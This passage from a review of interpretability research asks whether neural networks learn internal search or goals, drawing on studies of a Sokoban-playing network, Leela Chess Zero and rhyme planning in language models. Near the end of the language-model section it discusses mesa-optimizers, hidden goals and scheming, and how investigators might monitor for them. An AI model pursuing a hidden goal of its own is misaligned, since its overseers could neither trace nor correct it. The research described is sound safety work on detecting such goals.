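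Two tools from 2026 show how much the method matters. Arghal and colleagues might have concluded that GPT-OSS-20B did not use its information about the grid if they had patched only single layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues came close to replacing a target when they edited what their coding model's attention heads read, but that target was written in the prompt. Implicit optimization has no such instruction to swap, so an investigator would first have to find the target inside the network. Neither tool has shown a network comparing candidates.

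Researchers could measure how often a tool misses search by testing it on networks with a built-in search procedure, including some that spread the procedure across many layers or keep backup copies of it. They could also test it on networks trained on tasks that seem to require looking ahead, such as chess, where failing to find search would be more surprising.

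## Do game-playing networks learn to search?

Games are a good place to look for learned search because their rules are exact and researchers can say in advance what a plan would contain. Researchers have closely studied two networks. One plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and learned from reward with no planner built in. The other picks moves for the chess engine Leela Chess Zero and learned to imitate a program that searches.

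### A network that makes time to compute

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there and may make the level unsolvable. The standard levels have 8×8 squares inside the outer walls. During training, the network earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It lost 0.1 points for every step and 1 for pushing a box off a target. Solving a level in 30 steps, with each box placed once, earned 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points.

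*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019) introduced the network's design. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. When a layer updates a square, it uses mainly the values at that square and its neighbours. The three layers run three times before each move, for nine layers of computation in a row. The grids carry over to the next move. The network has no simulator of the game and no built-in procedure for comparing plans.

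An agent that plans should handle new layouts and benefit from more time to compute, and this network did both. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and showed it the opening position for six extra steps before it moved. This raised its success rate by 4.7%, with the largest gains on levels with long solutions. Without the extra time, the network pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on the levels that it could solve only with that time.

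The trained network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, and making the network wait for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early ones. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a circle with waiting steps, the network then followed its original route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. So the circles seem mainly to give the network more time to compute. But extra time could help a network that keeps improving one guess as much as a network that compares alternatives.

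### Reading the plan and editing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held at that square, yet it did far better than a probe trained on the raw board. When the predictions were drawn as arrows, they usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

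These routes formed gradually and seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network replaced a direct route that turned out to be blocked with a longer one. In others it reassigned a box to a different target. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate.

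To test whether the network used these routes, they built levels with one short and one long route, either for the player or for a box. They then edited the activations so that the probes would output "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. For comparison, they made edits of similar size using untrained probes.

| Layer edited | Player took the long route | Same, untrained probe | Box took the long route | Same, untrained probe |
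|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits marked only the start of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest, so the edits are unlikely to have worked just by disrupting the network. However, the levels were simple and hand-made, with two obvious solutions, and an edit might only have switched the network from one familiar answer to another.

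Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on difficult standard levels. Their edits changed a box's direction as intended 49.3% of the time, or 82.5% if success meant that at least one of the three alternative directions worked without obviously trapping the box. When they stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. They could also read box movements 50 steps ahead with about 90% accuracy.

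Even so, they concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the network did not search. They had failed to find a value attached to each plan, and the thinking time a level required did not match the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

### How one path wins

A year later, members of the same team examined the weights and reached a different conclusion in *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that 59 of the network's 96 channels hold parts of planned paths. A strong value in a "box down" channel, for example, means that the player will later push a box down from that square. Some channels hold moves due within about ten steps and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that cross the same square in different directions. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from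 earlier steps, the success rate fell by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels.

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down then right, or right then down. One set of weights uses the board to place short pieces of path beside the box and the target. A second set extends each piece one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A third set lets paths turn, but it is weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them. Walls and targets contribute negative values that keep paths from spreading into them. Within a few rounds, both routes appear on the grid.

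The "down" and "right" channels now have similar values at the box's square, and each suppresses the other. Suppose, as a simplification, that in every round each direction's new value is 1.5 times its old value minus half of the other's. If "down" starts at 0.52 and "right" at 0.48, the values become 0.54 and 0.46, then 0.58 and 0.42. After four rounds they are 0.82 and 0.18, and a fifth pushes "right" below zero, so the small initial advantage decides the route. In the real network, the weights gave "down" a slight advantage, and it won. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

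The same weights allow the network to abandon a bad path. On one 20×20 level, the path growing backwards from the target continued straight at a junction because straight extension is stronger than turning. It later turned a corner and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall then spread back along the path to the junction, weakening the first choice until the alternative replaced it and joined the path coming from the box.

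Taufeeque and colleagues then forced the value at that wall to be positive. The network now kept the path in its plan, even though it ran through the wall. This is close to the third of the four levels of evidence described earlier, in which researchers change a predicted consequence and check that the route's value changes accordingly. On a sample drawn from 512 levels, the same change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from weakening in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. The short-term channels also use negative values to choose between competing directions, which may explain the lower figure.

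Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar path channels and extension weights, so the mechanism does not seem to be an accident of one training run. In the original network, the pattern of mutual suppression appeared within the first 1% of training.

### Plans that fade on larger boards

The network's output stage accepts only boards of the size used in training. To test larger boards, the 2024 team replaced that stage with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The network could then solve some puzzles with three to four times the area of its training levels. But on boards of 16×16 or larger, it always failed on zig-zag corridors, which need a long path and involve hardly any choices, however long it ran.

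This happens because a path loses strength as it grows. On a 40×40 board, plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares. The 2025 team found that multiplying the weights that maintain the grids by 1.2 let the network solve zig-zags up to 25×25 and a 40×40 version of the level with the misleading junction. At 1.4, the plan on the 40×40 board got stuck in a loop and the values elsewhere changed chaotically.

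The right factor lies in a narrow range because its effect compounds with each new square. If a path kept 85% of its strength with each new square, it would have 9% left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 would raise the 85% to 102%, so the path would hold its strength. Multiplying by 1.4 would raise it to 119%, and the path would grow more than 13-fold over 15 squares, too strong for a negative value at a dead end to cancel.

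The fading is a real difference between this network and a textbook search program, which keeps the start of a route in memory however long the route is. The repair is still good evidence for the researchers' account of the mechanism, because they used that account to choose which weights to change, and the failures went away.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

The researchers think so. Their forum post *Pacing outside the box* presented the network as the clear-cut example the field had lacked. In the slides for a later talk, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call it a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer", but also state that they had found only "sort of a value function".

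Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires internal search and an objective that the system explicitly represents. The evidence for search is strong. The network holds several partial routes at once, extends them by rules that approximate the game's, drops routes that fail, and keeps one that succeeds.

The evidence for a represented objective is weaker. An ordinary planner scores each plan with a separate function, but in this network the value that marks a square as part of a path also serves as the path's score. That score does not track reward. In one experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two unfinished paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one, even though training had penalized every step. When the longer path needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose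 the shorter one. It usually picks short routes because they connect first, not because it measures their length.

The network represents where the targets are, and its paths stop there, so one can call it a mesa-optimizer with the objective of connecting each box to a target. This is a fair description of how it finds a route for one box, but it is less convincing for a whole level, where the order of the boxes matters because one can block another. The network handles each box separately, and the researchers cannot yet explain when it switches between boxes.

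Its objective is also close to what training rewarded, so this is not a case of a hidden or unwanted goal. It shows only that training can build a search procedure that nobody designed. The architecture probably helped. The network applies the same weights at every square and in every round, so training had to discover the path-extending operation only once. Bush and colleagues left open whether a generic agent in a generic environment would learn to plan.

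### What Leela represents about future moves

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. The studies below switch off the external search and examine the network's choice after a single pass. Most of them use a version of the network that is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. Unlike the Sokoban network, it cannot run its layers again to compute for longer.

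The network was trained to imitate an external search. In self-play games, the search visits promising moves more often, and the network learns to reproduce each move's share of the visits. If the search made 600 of its 800 visits to one move, the network should give that move a probability of 75%. Training therefore requires only an amortized policy.

The first strong evidence that the network nevertheless looks ahead came from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

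For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then took Leela's activations from the altered board and patched them, one square at a time, into its run on the original. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding that square, the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential square in each puzzle cut the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50% into 37%.

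They also found that one attention head in the twelfth layer often carries this information toward the decision by copying it from the third move's landing square to the first's. Deleting the link between these two squares, one of about 1.5 million links in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

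Other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the example, Jenner and colleagues would block the links from h4 in the rook heads, so that the network could not use them to compute what a rook on h4 would attack. Blocking the matching links lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

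These results cover only hard puzzles that Leela solved and that had one best line of play. The researchers did not test whether Leela compares that line with others, and they used the word "search" only for such a comparison.

### Alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted these moves less accurately than the third, and the seventh seemed to be near the limit. Cruz also selected 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, in which Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line.

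So Leela holds information about the later moves of at least two lines, and both affect its choice. This is closer to search than holding information about one line, but it also has a simpler explanation. Leela scores each legal move and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so lowering the score of one line's first move makes the other moves more probable, even if no part of the network compares the lines before that final step.

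Cruz's results also depended heavily on the geometry of the puzzle. The attention head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to. It also mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head mattered more in those that did not. These differences look like a collection of specialized patterns. But the heads responded in much the same way whether an arrangement occurred on moves one to three or three to five, so the network seems to reuse the same operations at different depths. Cruz could not determine whether this was planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

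A learned pattern could produce some of these findings. A network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 often works when a rook can reach h4. The pattern involves h4, so changing the activations there would affect the choice of move, and a probe could read h4 from them. No part of the network would have to propose the line and check where it leads. The rook-head experiment is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the network uses the consequences of the rook's arrival.

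Strong play is not enough to show that a network searches. In *Grandmaster-level chess without search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to imitate the evaluations of the chess engine Stockfish, which does search. The transformer estimates how good each legal move is, and a simple program plays the one with the highest estimate. Together they search one move deep, and anything further ahead depends on what the network has learned. Jenner and colleagues noted that this transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength, so it may look ahead internally in the same way. It might equally have learned patterns that reproduce Stockfish's evaluations without looking ahead.

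### Solutions that the network finds and drops

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela would play if its computation stopped after each layer. The early choices are weak. The network plays at a rating of about 1,100 after 12 of its 15 layers, and about 2,270 after all 15. Yet in many puzzles, a middle layer already prefers the correct move and the final output is a different one. If Leela chose moves by comparing where they lead, finding the winning line should usually settle the choice.

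Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect, and probes could still read the move. But in 68.3% of cases, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. When the researchers steered the network away from its late preference for safe play, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

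Leela has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues compared the estimates after the correct move and after the move Leela chose. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move, so a program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have fixed nearly all of the mistakes. In these positions, at least, a single pass through the network does not do the equivalent of that short search. Look-ahead seems to influence the move, but learned habits can outweigh it.

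*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mistake by a newer Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Any program that searched one move ahead would find the checkmate.

Lin and colleagues broke the network's computation into simpler features and traced which of them raised or lowered the probability of each candidate move. For the queen move, the relevant features included the squares White's bishop controlled and the defence Black's rook provided. They attributed the wrong choice to features that overweighted a pawn's defensive role. The candidates had largely separate, parallel pathways, as one might expect in a network that scores every move from its starting and landing squares. This shows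 that Leela evaluates several candidates, which is part of what search requires. But a network could also score them by adding up stored tactical judgements, without following each move to its consequences.

Cruz suggested testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, which should hurt a network that relies on stored patterns more than one that searches. But Leela could fail such a test even if it does search, because its weights encode how the pieces normally move and its input has no way to represent a rule change. A fairer test would use a network that receives the rules along with the position.

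## Do models trained to predict text plan ahead?

Looking ahead helps a network choose chess moves, but a language model's training scores it only on the next token. Training may still teach the model to prepare for later tokens, because at each token a transformer can use the internal states it computed at earlier ones. If something computed at the fifth token would help predict the twelfth, then reducing the error at the twelfth pushes the model to compute it, even if it doesn't help predict the sixth.

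### Preparation or by-product?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two explanations for why a model's activations contain information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it will help predict later tokens, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too. For example, recognizing that a text is a recipe can help predict both the next token and the fiftieth.

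To separate the two, they changed the training. Let ℓᵢ be the error at position *i*, and let *θ*ⱼ be the model's weights as used at position *j*. Ordinary training sums the effects ∂ℓᵢ/∂*θ*ⱼ for every pair with *j* ≤ *i*, so errors at later positions shape earlier computations. Myopic training keeps only the terms with *i* = *j*. A myopic model can still use its earlier states, but training never adjusts those states to help with later tokens. The difference in error between the ordinary and myopic models, the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

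Wu and colleagues first tried a task where preparing ahead helps. A small two-layer transformer reads a sequence of random numbers. Usually the right answer at each position is the current number, but with probability *p* it is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers. Such a small model has difficulty computing ten sines at once, but it can more easily compute one at each position, store it, and add up the stored values when needed. When *p* is 1%, about 90% of the stored sines are never used (0.99¹⁰ is 0.90), but the ordinary model learned to store them anyway. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero.

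Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with 124 million parameters. The average error was 3.28 nats per token with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, which doesn't adjust the model's earlier states to help it predict later tokens. A version that could not read any earlier states scored 5.33. Reading them therefore reduced the error by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model kept 94% of that reduction. So most of the useful information seems to have been breadcrumbs, meaning information computed to predict the next token that also helps predict later ones. In the Pythia models, which go up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size.

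### Features with no immediate use

A third possibility arises because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If it learns to compute something where it helps with the next token, it may compute the same thing where it doesn't. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, called this circuit sharing. They developed a way to divide each training update into the parts due to the next token's error, to later errors through pre-caching, and to circuit sharing.

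This analysis was applied to a transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello. Probes could read the contents of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than those of squares that do. For squares with no effect on the next legal moves, the training pressure from predicting the next token was indistinguishable from zero. Both pre-caching and circuit sharing contributed, so a feature with no immediate use isn't necessarily preparation for later predictions.

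In small models trained on children's stories, probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well after myopic training as after ordinary training, but the average error was 3.29 after myopic training and 2.53 after ordinary training. This gap of 0.76 is much larger than the 0.12 that Wu and colleagues found in a bigger model, so the benefit of pre-caching must depend on more than a model's size. The text and the length of training may also matter.

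Rofin and colleagues then studied Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google. They removed features one at a time and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Features that mainly affected later tokens often related to code or the formal structure of a text. But these features contributed less than others to a readout that predicted words up to five tokens ahead. Rofin and colleagues considered this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result is an average over ordinary text, though, so a mechanism that operates only in rhyming verse would hardly affect it.

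### Changing the planned word in a poem

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model might have generated the line word by word and selected a rhyme only at the end, or it might have selected "rabbit" first and then generated a line leading to it.

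To find out, the researchers built a stand-in for the model that is easier to interpret, made of features that each tend to respond to one concept. They then traced which features had made "rabbit" likely and found that the important ones were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later made that word more likely.

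The same features also affected the words in between. At the line break, "rabbit" activated features associated with comparisons, which made the word "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing both the final word and the words leading up to it.

The researchers could also insert a word that was not among the model's candidates. Adding features for "green" made the model end the line with "green", even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". The edit had an effect only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

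This is good evidence that a model trained to predict text can choose a word in advance and write a line that leads to it. It also supports the objection, raised earlier against the lookup-table account, that a model can carry a plan forward in its internal states without writing it down. The evidence for internal search is weaker. The model held two candidate words and ended up with one, but the experiment did not show that it worked out a line for each and compared them. It could have recalled words that rhyme, favoured the one that went best with a carrot, and then used phrases that often lead to that word.

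The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They noted that their tool may have missed some and that the model may not always plan. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the evidence consisted of a few examples from one closed model, and that outsiders could not reproduce the results. Several groups have since looked for planning in open-weight models.

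### A definition with two conditions

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) bases a definition of planning on the Haiku result. Under this definition, a model plans if its internal representation of a word or concept causes it both to produce that word more than one token later (forward planning) and to produce earlier words that make the planned word fit (backward planning). Being able to decode the later word from the model's internal state is not enough to show planning.

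A model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent Austin before it writes "is". If removing this representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model is doing forward planning. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so there is no backward planning.

The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" is a simple test of both conditions. The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the model has to write "a" or "an" before the noun. "A" is much more common in English, so a model that ignores the upcoming noun should write "a".

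Hanna and Ameisen studied the internals of five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, even where "an" was correct, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did so in more than 80% of cases.

The smaller models sometimes failed even when they could work out the answer. In another test, the prompt said that there were five dogs and four went away, and it ended with "Now there". The next word should be "is" because one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction but still wrote "are 1 dog".

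In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the preceding article ("a" or "an"). They activated other features that favour "an". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, while multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in sentences the model had got wrong. This also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. Boosting random features did not help.

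Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the "accountant" features influence "an" mostly through intermediate steps, not through a simple association between the two words. When they boosted the "accountant" features while holding all the other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. They also thought it unlikely that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. Their reason was that the models also planned in the dog sentences, where "is 1 dog left" is much less plausible as a unit.

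These examples barely meet the definition. The planned word comes immediately after the word it affects, and a learned rule linking certain nouns to "an" could produce the same output without comparing alternatives.

### Rhyming without working backwards

Couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. The larger models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending caused the models to attend to the end of the first line and retrieve its sound. For example, after a first line ending in "stayed", one model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

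At the end of the first line, the researchers then suppressed the features for the original rhyme and added features for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if rhymes that match only in their vowels also count. This is evidence that the models plan ahead.

The edit also changed words earlier in the second line, but those changes did not necessarily prepare for the new rhyme. To check, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and edited lines, then had the model finish each while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier changes had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after the edited line, but it did so about equally often after both. Without steering, the model went back to the old rhyme almost 60% of the time, even when finishing the edited line.

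Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models lacked strong backward planning, though the largest showed hints of it over short distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". Adding such features to ordinary prose sometimes led the model to write a whole phrase that suited the word.

They suggested that backward planning is hard to learn because a model needs a different way of preparing for each kind of word. Teacher forcing may also reduce the pressure to learn it, since the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model would have written "a". Models that learn from their own outputs have to continue from such mistakes, so their training may encourage planning more.

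### Where the rhyme is stored and where it is used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether other models use the line break as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

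In couplets, probes at the line break did much better. In the largest model of each family, they also clearly outperformed probes at the first word of the second line, so the information was concentrated at the break. In Gemma-3, this advantage appeared at every size and rose from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

Ma and Rui then used activation patching to test whether the models relied on this information. For example, they ran a model on a line ending in "fright" and replaced its state at the line break with the state from a line ending in "fear". If the model used its state at the line break to choose its rhyme, its second line should now rhyme with "fear".

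This worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. Patching its most influential layer redirected the rhyme 63% of the time. The estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. In the other 13 models, patching the line break had little or no effect, even when all layers were patched at once. Most of them changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line, so they were presumably attending back to that word when they generated the rhyme.

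In Gemma-3-27B, the last word stopped affecting the rhyme at around layer 30 of 62, just as the line break began to affect it. Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads that copy information from the word to the break. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no measurable effect, but patching all five redirected the rhyme 46% of the time. A stricter test, which changed only what the five heads had copied from the last word, redirected it 57% of the time.

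Even in this model, the patched state may contain only the rhyme sound. The five heads copy information about a word the model has already read, which isn't the same as choosing the word it will write. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku were more specific, since they distinguished "rabbit" from "habit".

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion, calling implicit planning a universal mechanism after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme, they took the average difference between a model's activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activations at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme in every model, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

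To test for backward planning, suppose the first line ended in "brick" and the model continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to finish what is left. If it still tends to write a word that rhymes with "brick", the remaining words must have been leading to that rhyme. This happened more often than chance in all the models, including for rhymes that the researchers had added by steering.

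| Experiment | Models | Where an edit changed the rhyme | Did the earlier words prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 experiment | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The line break | Yes, in the examples examined |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14 billion parameters | The end of the first line | No strong evidence |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models in three families | The line break in Gemma-3-27B, the last word in most others | Not tested |
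| Maar and colleagues | 23 models in four families | The last word in all, the line break in a few | Yes, to some extent in all |

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a plan. Maar and colleagues treat the last word of the first line as a place where the model may store one. But editing the activations there is much like changing the word. A model that generated the second line without a plan, and used the first line's rhyme only when it reached the final word, would respond the same way. Steering at the last word of the first line therefore shows that the model uses that line's rhyme, but not that it selected anything in advance.

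The choice of models explains some of the other differences. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B uses the line break, while the Qwen3 and Llama models hardly do, and Ma and Rui found the same. Size alone does not explain this, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. However, Maar and colleagues also found backward planning in Qwen3 models, the family in which Hanna and Ameisen found little, so the choice of models can't explain all the differences.

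The two tests of backward planning measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it generated the last word, which may have hidden a small contribution from the preceding words. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so their test can detect a weaker effect, but it can also detect effects unrelated to planning. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, after which "light" is a likely ending even if rhyme has no influence on the model's output. Averaging over many lines should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

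The preparation may also begin late in the line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affected word choice only near its end. This is consistent with the short phrases that Hanna and Ameisen found. Both results suggest that many open-weight models prepare for a rhyme over the last few words, and there is less evidence that they plan a whole line around it.

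Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers need "a" or "an", and steering at the question mark shifted the choice of article in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen found that small Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". These results are compatible, because a representation can influence the article when researchers strengthen it, yet be too weak on its own to overcome the model's tendency to write "a".

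### Longer plans and newer models

How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held a good deal about much later ones. Information about several possible continuations would be more relevant to whether a model searches. *Before the Choice* (2026) notes that earlier work found traces of correct continuations that a model did not use, but warns that such traces may come from stored knowledge of the task, computation happening at the time, or the decoder itself.

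Repetitive output can be mistaken for evidence of planning. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters to list 60 random guesses of people's heights. The models' activations predicted distant guesses less well than near ones. But as the lists grew, activations from eight tokens before a guess came to explain about 80% of the variation in one model's guesses and nearly all of it in the other's. Yan and colleagues interpreted this as the models settling on a plan. However, the models always wrote their most probable token, so they may have fallen into repeating patterns, which would make later numbers predictable without planning.

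There is some evidence of planning in Claude Opus 4.6, a more recent leading model. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* introduced a method that translates activations into ordinary sentences. One language model writes a description of an activation, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the method produced descriptions of it planning to end the line with "rabbit".

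This suggests that the behaviour found in Claude 3.5 Haiku persists in a much more capable model. However, a description is weaker evidence than a successful edit, because the model writing the description might infer a likely rhyme from information about the first line. The myopia gap, the accuracy of probes at the line break and the success of backward planning in Qwen-3 all increased with model size, which also suggests that larger models plan more.

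### Is a planned word a goal?

In the couplet experiments, the aim comes from the prompt. A couplet has to rhyme, so the model picks a word that rhymes, and the plan ends once the model has written that word. A plan this brief, made to meet a request, is not evidence of implicit optimization.

These models also don't seem to have a general planner that could serve any goal. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing "an" and for completing couplets. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little to answering questions. Training seems to have produced separate solutions to these problems, which is closer to an amortized policy than to a search procedure that can be given a new goal.

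To look for a lasting goal, an investigator could search for a feature that becomes active in many unrelated conversations, then suppress it and check whether the model's choices all shift away from the same outcome. They could also insert words into a half-written line that make "rabbit" an awkward ending. A model that is keeping to a plan should find another way to reach the word, while a model that follows whatever phrase comes next should end the line differently. Reaching "rabbit" anyway would show only that the plan lasted for one line.

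A model that plans only weakly when it writes couplets could still have a lasting goal. It could store a preference in its weights and apply it again at every token, much as the coding model described earlier seems to reread its instructions. The model could then push consistently towards an outcome without ever holding a long plan in its activations.

Hanna and Ameisen connect their work to scheming, in which a model secretly works towards goals of its own. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, but recommend monitoring planning as models grow. A hidden goal would be harder to trace than a rhyme because there may be no single word that reveals it. They suggest starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a recommendation, and tracing which features led to it. An investigator would first have to find a pattern of activations that corresponds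 to the action, which few researchers have tried.

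## Is learning from examples in the prompt a form of optimization?

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt contains questions and answers about the capitals of France, England and Spain, followed by a question about the capital of Germany, a model will usually continue with "Berlin". Without the examples, it might continue with another question. The model's weights do not change while it processes the prompt, so anything it learns from the prompt must be in its activations.

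*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) shows one way that learning from examples in the prompt could be a form of optimization. Developers use gradient descent to set a network's weights, and small transformers can learn to carry out a form of gradient descent themselves while they run. If large language models did the same, each would contain an optimizer that nobody designed.

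### One gradient step in an attention layer

Suppose each example in a prompt is a pair of numbers, an input *x* and an answer *y*, and the task is to find a slope *w* so that *w* × *x* predicts *y*. The squared error over *N* examples is

*L*(*w*) = (1/2*N*) Σ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Gradient descent starts with a guess and changes it in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount that depends on the learning rate *η*. At *w* = 0, the derivative of the error is −(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. After one step, *w* is therefore *η* times the average of *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the prediction for a new input *q* is

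(*η*/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ · *q*)

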